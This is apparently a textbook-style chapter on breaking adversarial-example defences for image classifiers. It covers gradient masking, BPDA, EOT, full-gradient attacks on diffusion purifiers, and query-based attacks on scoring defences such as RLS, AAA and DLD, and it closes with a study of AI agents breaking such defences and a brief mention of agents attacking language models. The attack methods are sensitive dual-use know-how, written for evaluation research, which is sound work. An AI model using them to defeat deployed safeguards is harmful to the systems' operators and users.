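Koziak and Guo could attack SAFER directly because its random alterations have derivatives. Other defences mask their gradients with a step whose derivative is zero, undefined or too unstable to use. Masking can also happen by accident, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) uses the term for both intended and accidental masking.

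### A step function that protects nothing

Suppose a defender adds a step function to the 784-pixel classifier, so that it outputs 1 for a positive score and 0 for any other:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x) > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The output is flat on both sides of the decision boundary, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it doesn't exist. FGSM takes the sign of zero and leaves the image unchanged. The classifier would appear almost perfectly robust in an evaluation that used only FGSM and PGD. But $h$ gives every image the same label as the original classifier did. The image that PGD found on the original classifier still scores −2.92, so $h$ still puts it in the wrong class. An attacker only has to delete the step function to find that image.

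Robustness depends on how far an image is from the decision boundary. The clean image crosses the boundary when every pixel moves by 0.026 in the right direction, with or without the step function. When the defender in the earlier example halved the weights twice, the gradient also shrank, but the required change grew to 0.102 per pixel, just over the budget of 0.1. A small gradient can therefore occur whether or not the model is robust.

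Rounding errors can also mask a gradient. If the defender multiplies every score by 200, no label changes, but the probability of the wrong class for the clean image falls to about $10^{-87}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to that probability, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Defensive distillation masked gradients in much the same way, which is why Carlini and Wagner could defeat it by using the logits.

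*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. *Shattered* gradients come from operations without a useful derivative or from numerical faults. *Stochastic* gradients come from randomness, which attackers handle with EOT. *Vanishing* or *exploding* gradients come from long chains of computation, because backpropagation multiplies one factor per step. Over a hundred steps, factors of 0.9 shrink a gradient to about 0.00003 of its size, while factors of 1.1 make it about 14,000 times larger.

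### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Many defences clean an image with a preprocessing step $g$ and pass the result to an ordinary classifier $f$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)},$$

where the matrix $J_g$ contains the derivative of every output pixel of $g$ with respect to every input pixel. The attacker can compute the gradient of $f$, so the only obstacle is $J_g$. But the preprocessing has to leave the picture recognisable, which means that $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can therefore pretend that $g$ is the identity function, whose matrix of derivatives is the identity matrix:

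$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

The attacker runs the image through the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change the original image. This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In the general form, the attacker replaces any layer that lacks a useful gradient with a similar smooth function, but only on the backward pass. Using the smooth function on the forward pass as well was completely ineffective against one of the defences tested in *Obfuscated Gradients* and much less effective against another.

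Suppose the defender of the 784-pixel classifier rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, spaced 0.067 apart. The derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker replaces the rounding with the identity function when computing the gradient. This recovers the original weights, and the attacker uses them to move every pixel by 0.1, or 1.5 levels. Each rounded value moves by one or two levels, depending on where the pixel started, and by 1.5 on average. The score falls by an average of 3.92, the same as without the defence.

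The rounding's true slope is 0 at almost every point, so the stand-in's slope of 1 is wrong at almost every point. It still works because it matches the rounding's average slope over the distance the attack covers. A rough match can be enough, since this classifier fails once about 63% of the gradient signs are right. The errors make each step less efficient, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

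The identity function is a poor approximation of a defence that changes much of the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how several defences change clean images. JPEG compression and simple blurring filters changed them little, while purifiers based on diffusion models made larger, structured changes. BPDA was much less effective against those purifiers.

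### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients* tested these attacks on nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, under the threat model set in each paper.

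| Defence | Source of masking | Dataset | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered gradients | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Input transformations | Shattered gradients and randomness | ImageNet | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered gradients | CIFAR-10 | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0 |
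| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding gradients | CIFAR-10 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding gradients | MNIST | 55 |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15 |

(The budgets differ, so the rows aren't a ranking. Cascade adversarial training, for example, faced only half the budget of ordinary adversarial training.)

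Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a list of ones and zeros, like the marks that a rising thermometer has passed. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 changes nothing, and raising it to 0.71 switches on another digit. As a stand-in for digit $k$ out of $l$, the attackers used

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1),$$

which rises smoothly once $x$ passes $k/l$. (The paper says that rounding this down gives the real encoding, but it has to be rounded up.) The defence's designers had built their own attack for the encoded inputs, and it left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. BPDA left none.

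The designers also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network hadn't learned to resist strong attacks because it had trained against the designers' weak one.

The five "input transformations" in the table include JPEG compression and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. The designers reported over 60% accuracy for the best of them, and thought it particularly important that the attacker not know the random choices. The attackers used the identity function as a stand-in for JPEG compression and combined BPDA with EOT for quilting. They made the classifier output their chosen wrong class for every image. The designers told them that quilting may work better against someone who doesn't know the exact process,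 which would make it a defence by secrecy.

PixelDefend uses a generative model that estimates how probable an image is. It searches near the incoming image for a more probable one, on the theory that perturbed images are improbable. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and dismissed an attack through the whole search because it would take a lot of computation and the gradients would vanish. The attackers treated the search as the identity function on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%.

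Defense-GAN has a similar aim. It replaces each image with the closest match that a generator $G$ can produce from some list of numbers $z$. Differentiating through the search for $z$ is difficult, so the attackers searched directly for a $z$ whose image $G(z)$ resembled a clean digit but fooled the classifier. Such images exist, and a perfect version of the defence would return them unchanged. The real defence searches imperfectly and alters them, which made the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images.

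Designers still present missing derivatives as a strength. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) defends vision transformers that save computation by ignoring unimportant parts of an image against attacks that force them to process everything. The defence randomly resizes the image, smooths it and applies JPEG compression, partly because compression makes gradient-based perturbations harder to craft. On one network, it cut the attack's success rate from 60.6% to 7.5%. That attack appears to have used gradients of the network alone, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would fare against BPDA with EOT, which had defeated JPEG compression and random resizing eight years earlier.

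### Diffusion purification

The hardest modern defences to evaluate use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. Nie and colleagues proposed the best-known one, DiffPure, in 2022. It first mixes the incoming image with Gaussian noise $z$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, z,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps $t$ grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should drown the perturbation, and the model should redraw a natural image without it. As Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, explain, too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases the picture's content.

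Noise alone wouldn't give much protection. After 100 of the 1,000 steps in a standard schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16 of the brightness range, five times a perturbation of 8/255. But on the 784-pixel classifier, noise of this size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by 0.22, while the coordinated perturbation lowers it by 1.23. The classifier would still get the noisy image wrong in about 85% of draws. Most of the protection would have to come from the denoising network, which also has gradients. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that an attack with accurate gradients steers this network towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

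Those gradients are hard to compute because denoising runs a large network dozens of times or more in sequence, and ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every run, which quickly fills a processor's memory. DiffPure's evaluation used the adjoint method, which treats the denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation to obtain the gradient. This saves memory, but the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. When AutoAttack used these gradients, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 70.64%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists this figure among results that later work found to be too high.

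Lee and Kim used ordinary backpropagation through a shortened version of the purification process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. PGD with 20 EOT samples then left DiffPure with 46.8% accuracy, compared with 74.4% when the gradients came from the adjoint method and 81.5% when they came from BPDA. For GDMP, a related purifier, accuracy was 75.6% under BPDA and 24.1% with gradients from the shortened process.

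Exact gradients are possible too, with a technique called checkpointing. The attacker saves only the image after each denoising step. On the way back, they recompute one step at a time from the saved image and apply the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}} \, \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}.$$

The attack takes about twice as long, but the processor memory it needs no longer grows with the number of steps. Du, Hill and Cai used it to attack three purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 images in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026). Each attack had 100 PGD steps, 20 EOT samples per step and a budget of 8/255, and each final prediction averaged 50 purifications. The table shows percentage accuracy.

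| Defence | Clean | BPDA with EOT | Exact gradients with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3 | 86.1 | 41.8 |
| A diffusion model with discrete steps | 90.8 | 76.5 | 35.5 |
| An energy-based model | 84.5 | 49.8 | 6.1 |

The energy-based defence comes from *Stochastic Security*, the paper that urged evaluators to average over enough random draws. Du and colleagues retrained the defence with smoother activations. It takes 1,500 steps to purify an image, but ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150. *Stochastic Security* handled the randomness carefully but relied on poor gradients from BPDA, and it reported 54.9% accuracy.

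*ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% for DiffPure, so the better attacks by separate groups agree fairly well. The remaining accuracy seems to come mainly from fresh randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concluded that the purifiers themselves do little to remove perturbations. Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem, because longer processes damage the images too much. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that robust accuracy was highest at a moderate number of noise steps. Even 46% is far below the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench, which is about as accurate on clean images and needs no purifier.

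### Faulty gradients and lucky draws

Software mistakes can also mask gradients. Kassis and colleagues found several such mistakes in earlier attacks that used checkpointing. Rounding made some programs use slightly different time steps in the backward pass, and others failed to reproduce the random noise from the forward pass.

The most serious mistake was in the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to guide the denoising. The guidance is a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. The attack in the original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow, and the reported accuracy under attack was 92.67%. With the gradient computed correctly, accuracy was 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

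Measured accuracy also depends on how evaluators count errors. Many earlier tests purified each finished adversarial image only once, so the result could depend on a single random draw. On 256 CIFAR-10 images, Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 39.5% accuracy with a majority vote over ten purifications, but only 17.2% if one wrong answer among the ten counted as a successful attack. The lower figure is the relevant one when an attacker can resubmit an image.

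Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that EOT is a weak attack on purifiers because it averages gradients over random draws that call for different changes. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws. When Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients, it fooled DiffPure's majority vote on only three more images than the standard attack did, and it did worse against GDMP. Most of its apparent advantage may therefore have come from errors in the attacks it was compared with.

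Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which noise and denoising are less likely to remove. It left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. However, the attack limits the change with a measure of visual similarity instead of a maximum per pixel, so these results aren't comparable with those at 8/255. Accuracy was still only 0.78% when DiffPure was combined with an adversarially trained classifier. *TARO* (2026) reports that the same attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% for two standard purifiers, and that accuracy was substantially higher with its own newer purifier.

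Not every evaluation uses exact gradients yet. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which purifies the web pages that AI agents see, differentiates through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. But *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) replaces its whole purifier with the identity function when computing gradients, because exact gradients would take too much computation. Its attack uses 20 PGD steps and eight EOT samples. In experiments by Du and colleagues, that kind of attack made DiffPure look twice as robust as it was.

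### Warning signs, and why passing the tests proves little

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five results that suggest masking:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random search finds perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
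- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Its adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% under perturbations transferred from another network. AI-Guardian showed the third sign, since its designers' attacks mostly failed even with an absurdly large budget.

The large-budget test is easy to interpret because a change of 128/255 per pixel can turn any picture into the same flat grey, so a classifier can only guess. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* ran this test on ten web pages, and two purifiers kept 30% and 35% accuracy. Unless guessing is that accurate, the attack failed to find perturbations that exist. Running the normal attack for more steps also lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, so the original attack had stopped too early.

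A defence can also pass all five tests and still depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network during both adversarial training and use, had passed all five tests. They trained a ResNet-50 with five versions of the defence on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked it with ten PGD steps at a budget of 4/255.

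| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 78.1 | 50.9 | (no randomness) |
| With noise, range over five versions | 79.8–82.5 | 55.1–63.4 | 42.6–48.0 |

Under plain PGD, the noise seems to add 4 to 12 points of robust accuracy. When PGD uses 25 EOT samples, every noisy version is less robust than the network without noise. The noise may have weakened the attacks used in training, as thermometer encoding did, and made the network less robust to strong ones.

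Evaluators had been treating the absence of all five warning signs as evidence that an attack was working properly, a use that the list's inventors never claimed was valid. A warning sign is good evidence that an attack is failing for the wrong reason, but the absence of all five shows much less, because a moderately weakened attack can still improve with more steps and a larger budget. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the tests, though they acknowledge that even this won't catch every case.

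### AI agents that break defences

Finding the step that masks a gradient and writing a replacement has usually taken a human expert. GPT-4 wrote the code for the attack on AI-Guardian, but Carlini supplied the ideas. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do the whole job unaided. Starting from 612,495 papers, they chose 211 that proposed varied defences and had public code. They could get the code from only 46 of these papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 tidier implementations from a self-study course on attacking defences.

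The agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean images. It has to get the defence running, make it differentiable, try FGSM to check that the gradient is useful, and then run PGD. In the first version of the study, the best agent on the real-world code used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences running, made 22 differentiable, succeeded with FGSM on 13 and broke 11.

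Many of the failures involved masked gradients. In one case, an agent replaced the derivative of a troublesome operation with a function that returned the sum of the input pixels. This has the form of BPDA, but the function was unrelated to the defence. When PGD stalled because of an obfuscated gradient, the agent never found the right fix. The models also failed to break any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

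The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from later in 2025, reports that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of the course exercises. The newer Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models, which are much better at this kind of programming, so agents can probably break many more of these defences now. In a related task, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attacks on language models, and that these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

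## Private weights and attacks through queries

Attacks on masked gradients begin with a copy of the network. A defender can withhold that copy and keep the weights private by running the network on a server that accepts inputs and returns answers, but an attacker still learns something about the weights from every answer. The attacker can use the answers to train a surrogate model or to work out how to change a particular image.

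### Copying a model through its answers

A linear model that returns its score is the easiest to copy. If an attacker sends the 784-pixel classifier an all-black image, it returns the constant $b$. The attacker can then send 784 more images, each with a single white pixel, and each score is $b$ plus one weight. After 785 queries the attacker has the whole model and can run FGSM on any image without contacting the server again.

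A deep network has too many weights and kinks for this. The attacker instead sends the network a large set of images, records its outputs, and trains a surrogate to reproduce them. This may take many queries, but the attacker makes them only once and can then use the surrogate to perturb any number of images.

Recent query attacks mostly don't use a surrogate and work on one image at a time. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) dates the change to 2017, when an attack that estimated gradients directly from a model's scores outperformed attacks that used surrogates.

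### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees the scores can estimate one entry of the gradient by brightening pixel $i$ by a small amount $\mu$ and seeing how much the loss changes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + \mu e_i) - L(x)}{\mu},$$

where $e_i$ is an image with a 1 at pixel $i$ and zeros elsewhere. One query for the original image and one for each pixel give the whole gradient, so the 784-pixel classifier again takes 785 queries. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Forty steps of PGD would then need about 6 million queries, which would take 70 days at one per second.

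To save queries, attackers change all the pixels at once in random directions. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, describe the usual estimator. Averaged over $m$ directions, it is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \mu u_j) - L(x)}{\mu}\, u_j,$$

where each entry of $u_j$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. For small $\mu$ the fraction is close to $u_j \cdot \nabla_x L$, the slope of the loss in direction $u_j$. Multiplying this slope by $u_j$ gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient. The noise averages out, because the mean of $u_j u_j^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. (More exactly, the average is the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the loss, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proves.)

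The noise in each entry of $\hat{g}$ has a standard deviation of about $\|\nabla_x L\|_2 / \sqrt{m}$. On the 784-pixel classifier, the gradient has length 1.4 and each entry has size 0.05, so the estimate of an entry has the right sign with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{m}/28)$. With 100 directions, about 64% of the signs are right, just over the 62.8% needed to change the answer, and the score falls on average to −0.09. An attacker can therefore use 101 queries instead of 785.

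The number of directions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. In practice, attacks can use few directions per step because the errors from their many steps partly cancel. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, the NES attack used 30 directions per step on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. By the same calculation, each estimate had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the true gradient. NES still succeeded on 99.5% of images, after 347 queries on average. The Bandit attack reduces the number of queries by assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients and that the gradient changes little between steps.

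### Searching at random

An attacker can also work without estimating the gradient. Random search changes the input, queries the model, and keeps the change if it shrinks the *margin*, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Square, the most widely used attack of this type, recolours a randomly placed square of pixels at each step. SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, searches for the signs of the gradient's components by flipping groups of them at once.

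Dashtbani and colleagues ran these attacks on undefended networks with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (12.75/255) and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries for a successful attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | Queries | ImageNet success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 347 | 99.3% | 1,406 |
| Bandit | 100% | 213 | 99.6% | 428 |
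| SignHunter | 100% | 213 | 100% | 314 |
| Square | 100% | 115 | 100% | 74 |

When private weights were its only defence, the network failed on every image after an average of about a hundred queries per image, which takes less than two minutes at one query per second.

Query counts leave out the work attackers do on their own computers. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SoK* that evaluations should account for local running time, and report that some attacks could then have notably higher success rates.

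### Using labels alone

A service can make these attacks harder by returning only the predicted class. The attacker then cannot see the margin, and a small change to an image usually does not change that class.

Label-only attacks use only the model's predicted labels to estimate the direction of the gradient at the decision boundary. They start from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Near the boundary, small random changes flip the label about half the time. The attacker adds up the changes that produce the wrong label and subtracts the others, and the total points across the boundary, in the direction of the gradient.

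On the 784-pixel classifier, only about 131 labels from random points around the boundary give as many correct signs as 84 exact score differences, a ratio of $\pi/2$. But the attacker also needs queries to find the boundary, and in a deep network the boundary curves, so they have to repeat both steps as they change the image. Dashtbani and colleagues say attacks that use only labels usually take thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best attacks that use scores.

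### Hiding part of the gradient in hardware

Some models can't stay on a server. A model in a phone app, for example, is a file on a device that the attacker may own. Encrypting the file hides the weights only until the phone decrypts it to run the network.

Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, consider a similar problem in federated learning, where many devices train copies of one model on their own data. One participant could copy the model from their device's memory, use it to design a sticker that makes the model misread a road sign, and put the sticker where other participants' cars will encounter it.

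The Pelta defence uses an *enclave*, a protected area of the processor that the rest of the device can't read. Enclaves in phone chips may be too small to hold a whole model. Arm's TrustZone offers at most 30 MB in some settings, while a large vision transformer can exceed 500 MB. Pelta therefore protects only the first few layers. The attacker can compute the gradient back to the output of these layers, but needs the derivatives inside the enclave to continue the chain rule back to the input. Protecting a layer in the middle wouldn't work, because training leaves the correct gradients for the earlier layers in ordinary memory.

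Queyrut and colleagues report that Pelta reduced the success of six white-box attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They acknowledge that it provides no defence against black-box attacks. This is a serious gap when the model is on the attacker's own device, because the attacker can query it as often as they like, free of charge, and nobody else sees the queries. The 6 million queries that would take 70 days on a slow server could take hours on a fast processor.

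The attacker also has most of the network and could use it to train a replacement for the protected layers, as Rusu and colleagues did for secret keyed transformations.

### Adding noise to the answers

A server can still defend the network by returning less informative answers, for example by adding random noise to the input, the features inside the network, or the output scores.

Noise most affects gradient estimates based on small changes to the input. Suppose a defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the 784-pixel classifier's score. Brightening one pixel by 0.01 changes the score by 0.0005, while the noise in the difference between two scores is about 0.14, roughly 280 times as large. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in a random direction typically shifts the score by 0.14, about as much as the noise. An attacker can therefore get better estimates by making larger changes,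 or by repeating each query and averaging the answers.

Random Logit Scaling (RLS), the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies all the logits by a random number $m$, which it draws anew for each query. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, so accuracy stays the same. The probabilities change a lot, because the ratio between any two becomes

$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

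If the logits are 6, 4 and 1, the top two probabilities differ by 0.76. Multiplying the logits by $m = 0.5$ reduces this difference to 0.44, and multiplying them by $m = 3$ raises it to 0.995. When an attacker compares the outputs for two images, any change in the difference may therefore come only from the change in $m$.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested these defences with a version of Square that repeats each query and averages the outputs. The table shows the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the highest rate among the runs with 25, 50 and 100 repeats, which used a smaller set of images.

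| Defence | 1 query | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 25–100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% |
| Output noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 86.6% |
| RLS, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| RLS, $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% |

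RLS resisted averaging better than the other defences, but with enough repeats the attack still succeeded about three times in four. At 100 repeats, successful attacks on RLS used about 2,000 queries on average. This is roughly 18 times as many as Square used against an undefended network, but still practical for an attacker.

Averaging is also an inefficient way to attack RLS, because the same $m$ multiplies every logit. The attacker can cancel it by dividing one gap by another:

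$$\frac{m z_1 - m z_2}{m z_1 - m z_3} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}.$$

For logits of 6, 4 and 1, this ratio is 0.4 whatever $m$ is, and it reaches zero at the boundary between the top two classes. The randomness therefore doesn't affect an attacker who searches for images that lower the ratio. AutoAttack includes a loss of this form, which its designers chose because rescaling the logits doesn't change it. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits, so their threat model covers this attack, but they don't report testing it.

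If the service returns probabilities instead, the attacker can take logarithms first. This fails when the scaling is so strong that the smaller probabilities round to zero. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* suggests that RLS produces such rounded probabilities for some images. With $m$ as high as 1,000 they would be common, and all users, including honest ones, would receive little more than labels.

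### Scores that point the wrong way

Chen and colleagues took a different approach in 2022 with Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA). It adds no noise, but alters the scores so that progress looks like failure. In its simplest version, AAA-linear, the defence divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the slope inside each one. A true margin of $\mathcal{L}$ becomes

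$$D(\mathcal{L}) = 2\lfloor \mathcal{L}/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - \mathcal{L}.$$

With $\tau = 6$, a true margin of 5 is reported as 1. If the attacker changes the image so that the true margin falls to 4, the reported margin rises to 2, so an ordinary random search rejects the change.

An attacker who knows about the defence can look for higher reported margins instead. They can also recover the true margin, because applying $D$ a second time undoes the first. A later version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches so that neither direction always works.

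Dashtbani and colleagues got past AAA-sine with PendulumAttack. It searches for lower margins until it has failed several times in a row, then for higher ones until it gets stuck again, and keeps alternating. On CIFAR-10, ordinary Square succeeded on 45.8% of images. Adding PendulumAttack raised this to 74.9% when it changed direction after five failures and 81.4% when it did so after ten, but it needed nearly 3,000 queries per success, compared with 115 for ordinary Square.

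Fu and colleagues used essentially the same tactic and designed the Dashed Line Defense (DLD) to resist it. DLD cuts each interval into narrow strips that alternate between two formulas. For margins between 0 and $\tau$, these are

$$D_{\text{high}} = h\tau + (1-h)\,\mathcal{L}, \qquad D_{\text{low}} = h\tau - h\,\mathcal{L},$$

and higher intervals repeat the pattern. Fu and colleagues set $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$. Suppose an attacker lowers the true margin from 5.1 to 4. The reported margin drops from 5.37 to 0.6, so the search accepts the change. But true margins of 3, 2 and 1 appear as 3.9, 3.2 and 2.5. Each of these is real progress that looks like a setback, and the search gets stuck at 4.

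The table shows the percentage accuracy of a WideResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs under the Square attack with four search rules. The attack had a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries.

| Search rule | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only improvements | 1.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9 | 55.7 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |
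| Sometimes accept a worse image | 36.4 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Accept worse images less and less often | 58.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |

DLD has the highest worst-case accuracy, at 60.9%. But the rule that produced this figure is a poor attack, since it left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show that DLD stops a good attack.

A much better attack follows from the formulas. An attacker can tell from an answer which formula produced it, although Fu and colleagues argue otherwise. Within the first interval, $D_{\text{high}}$ is at least $h\tau$, which is 1.8 here, and $D_{\text{low}}$ is at most $h\tau$. A reported margin of 0.6 must therefore come from $D_{\text{low}}$, and the true margin is $(1.8 - 0.6)/0.3 = 4$. A reported 3.9 must come from $D_{\text{high}}$, which gives $(3.9 - 1.8)/0.7 = 3$. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$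 can decode every answer this way and run ordinary Square on the true margins, with no extra queries.

The defender would have to keep those two numbers secret, but the attacker could probably estimate them by gradually blending one image into another and seeing where the reported margin jumps. Fu and colleagues also prove that an attacker who accepts an image only when its reported margin is lower is exponentially unlikely to succeed, even with unlimited queries. The proof doesn't apply to an attacker who decodes the answers.

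### Gradient confusion

For each input, the gradient confusion defence computes how the logits depend on the pixels, then searches for false probabilities that keep the same top class but whose margin has a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true one. This adds about 15% to the time for each prediction. It also makes the reported confidence less useful, because on ImageNet the changes to the probabilities add up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for RLS.

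With a limit of 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images with no defence, 47.3% against RLS, 43.4% against AAA-sine and 30.7% against gradient confusion. The next table gives results for two adaptive versions of Square against a vision transformer on ImageNet.

| Defence | Averaging over 10 repeats | PendulumAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| RLS | 36.2% | 23.6% |
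| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* takes the higher figure in each row as the worst case, and by that measure gradient confusion is the most robust. But ordinary Square succeeded against it on 33.8% of images with the same transformer, more than either adaptive attack. Gradient confusion always gives the same answer to the same query, so averaging ten answers only uses up the query limit. These tests are therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would resist an attack designed for it.

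The false gradients are also not very far from the true ones. In one test on ten ImageNet images, the average angle between them ranged from about 25 to 84 degrees per image, and many were near 50. A small step along a gradient that is 50 degrees off still has 64% of the full effect, by the formula of Demontis and colleagues. In another test, on ten CIFAR-10 images during a Square attack, the average angle was only 25 to 28 degrees, which would leave about 90%. For small random steps, the chance of misjudging whether a change helps is the angle divided by 180 degrees, so a 50-degree error would mislead the search 28% of the time. That should slow an attacker down, but it doesn't explain why most attacks fail. The rest of the defence's effect may come from sudden jumps in the reported scores, which a better search could perhaps step over.

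RLS, DLD and gradient confusion leave the predicted label unchanged, so they don't reduce accuracy, but they can't stop a label-only attack either, as the RLS and DLD papers acknowledge. They also have no effect on a perturbation that the attacker has computed on a surrogate model. At best, they raise the number of queries an attacker needs from dozens to thousands.

### Evidence from deployed systems

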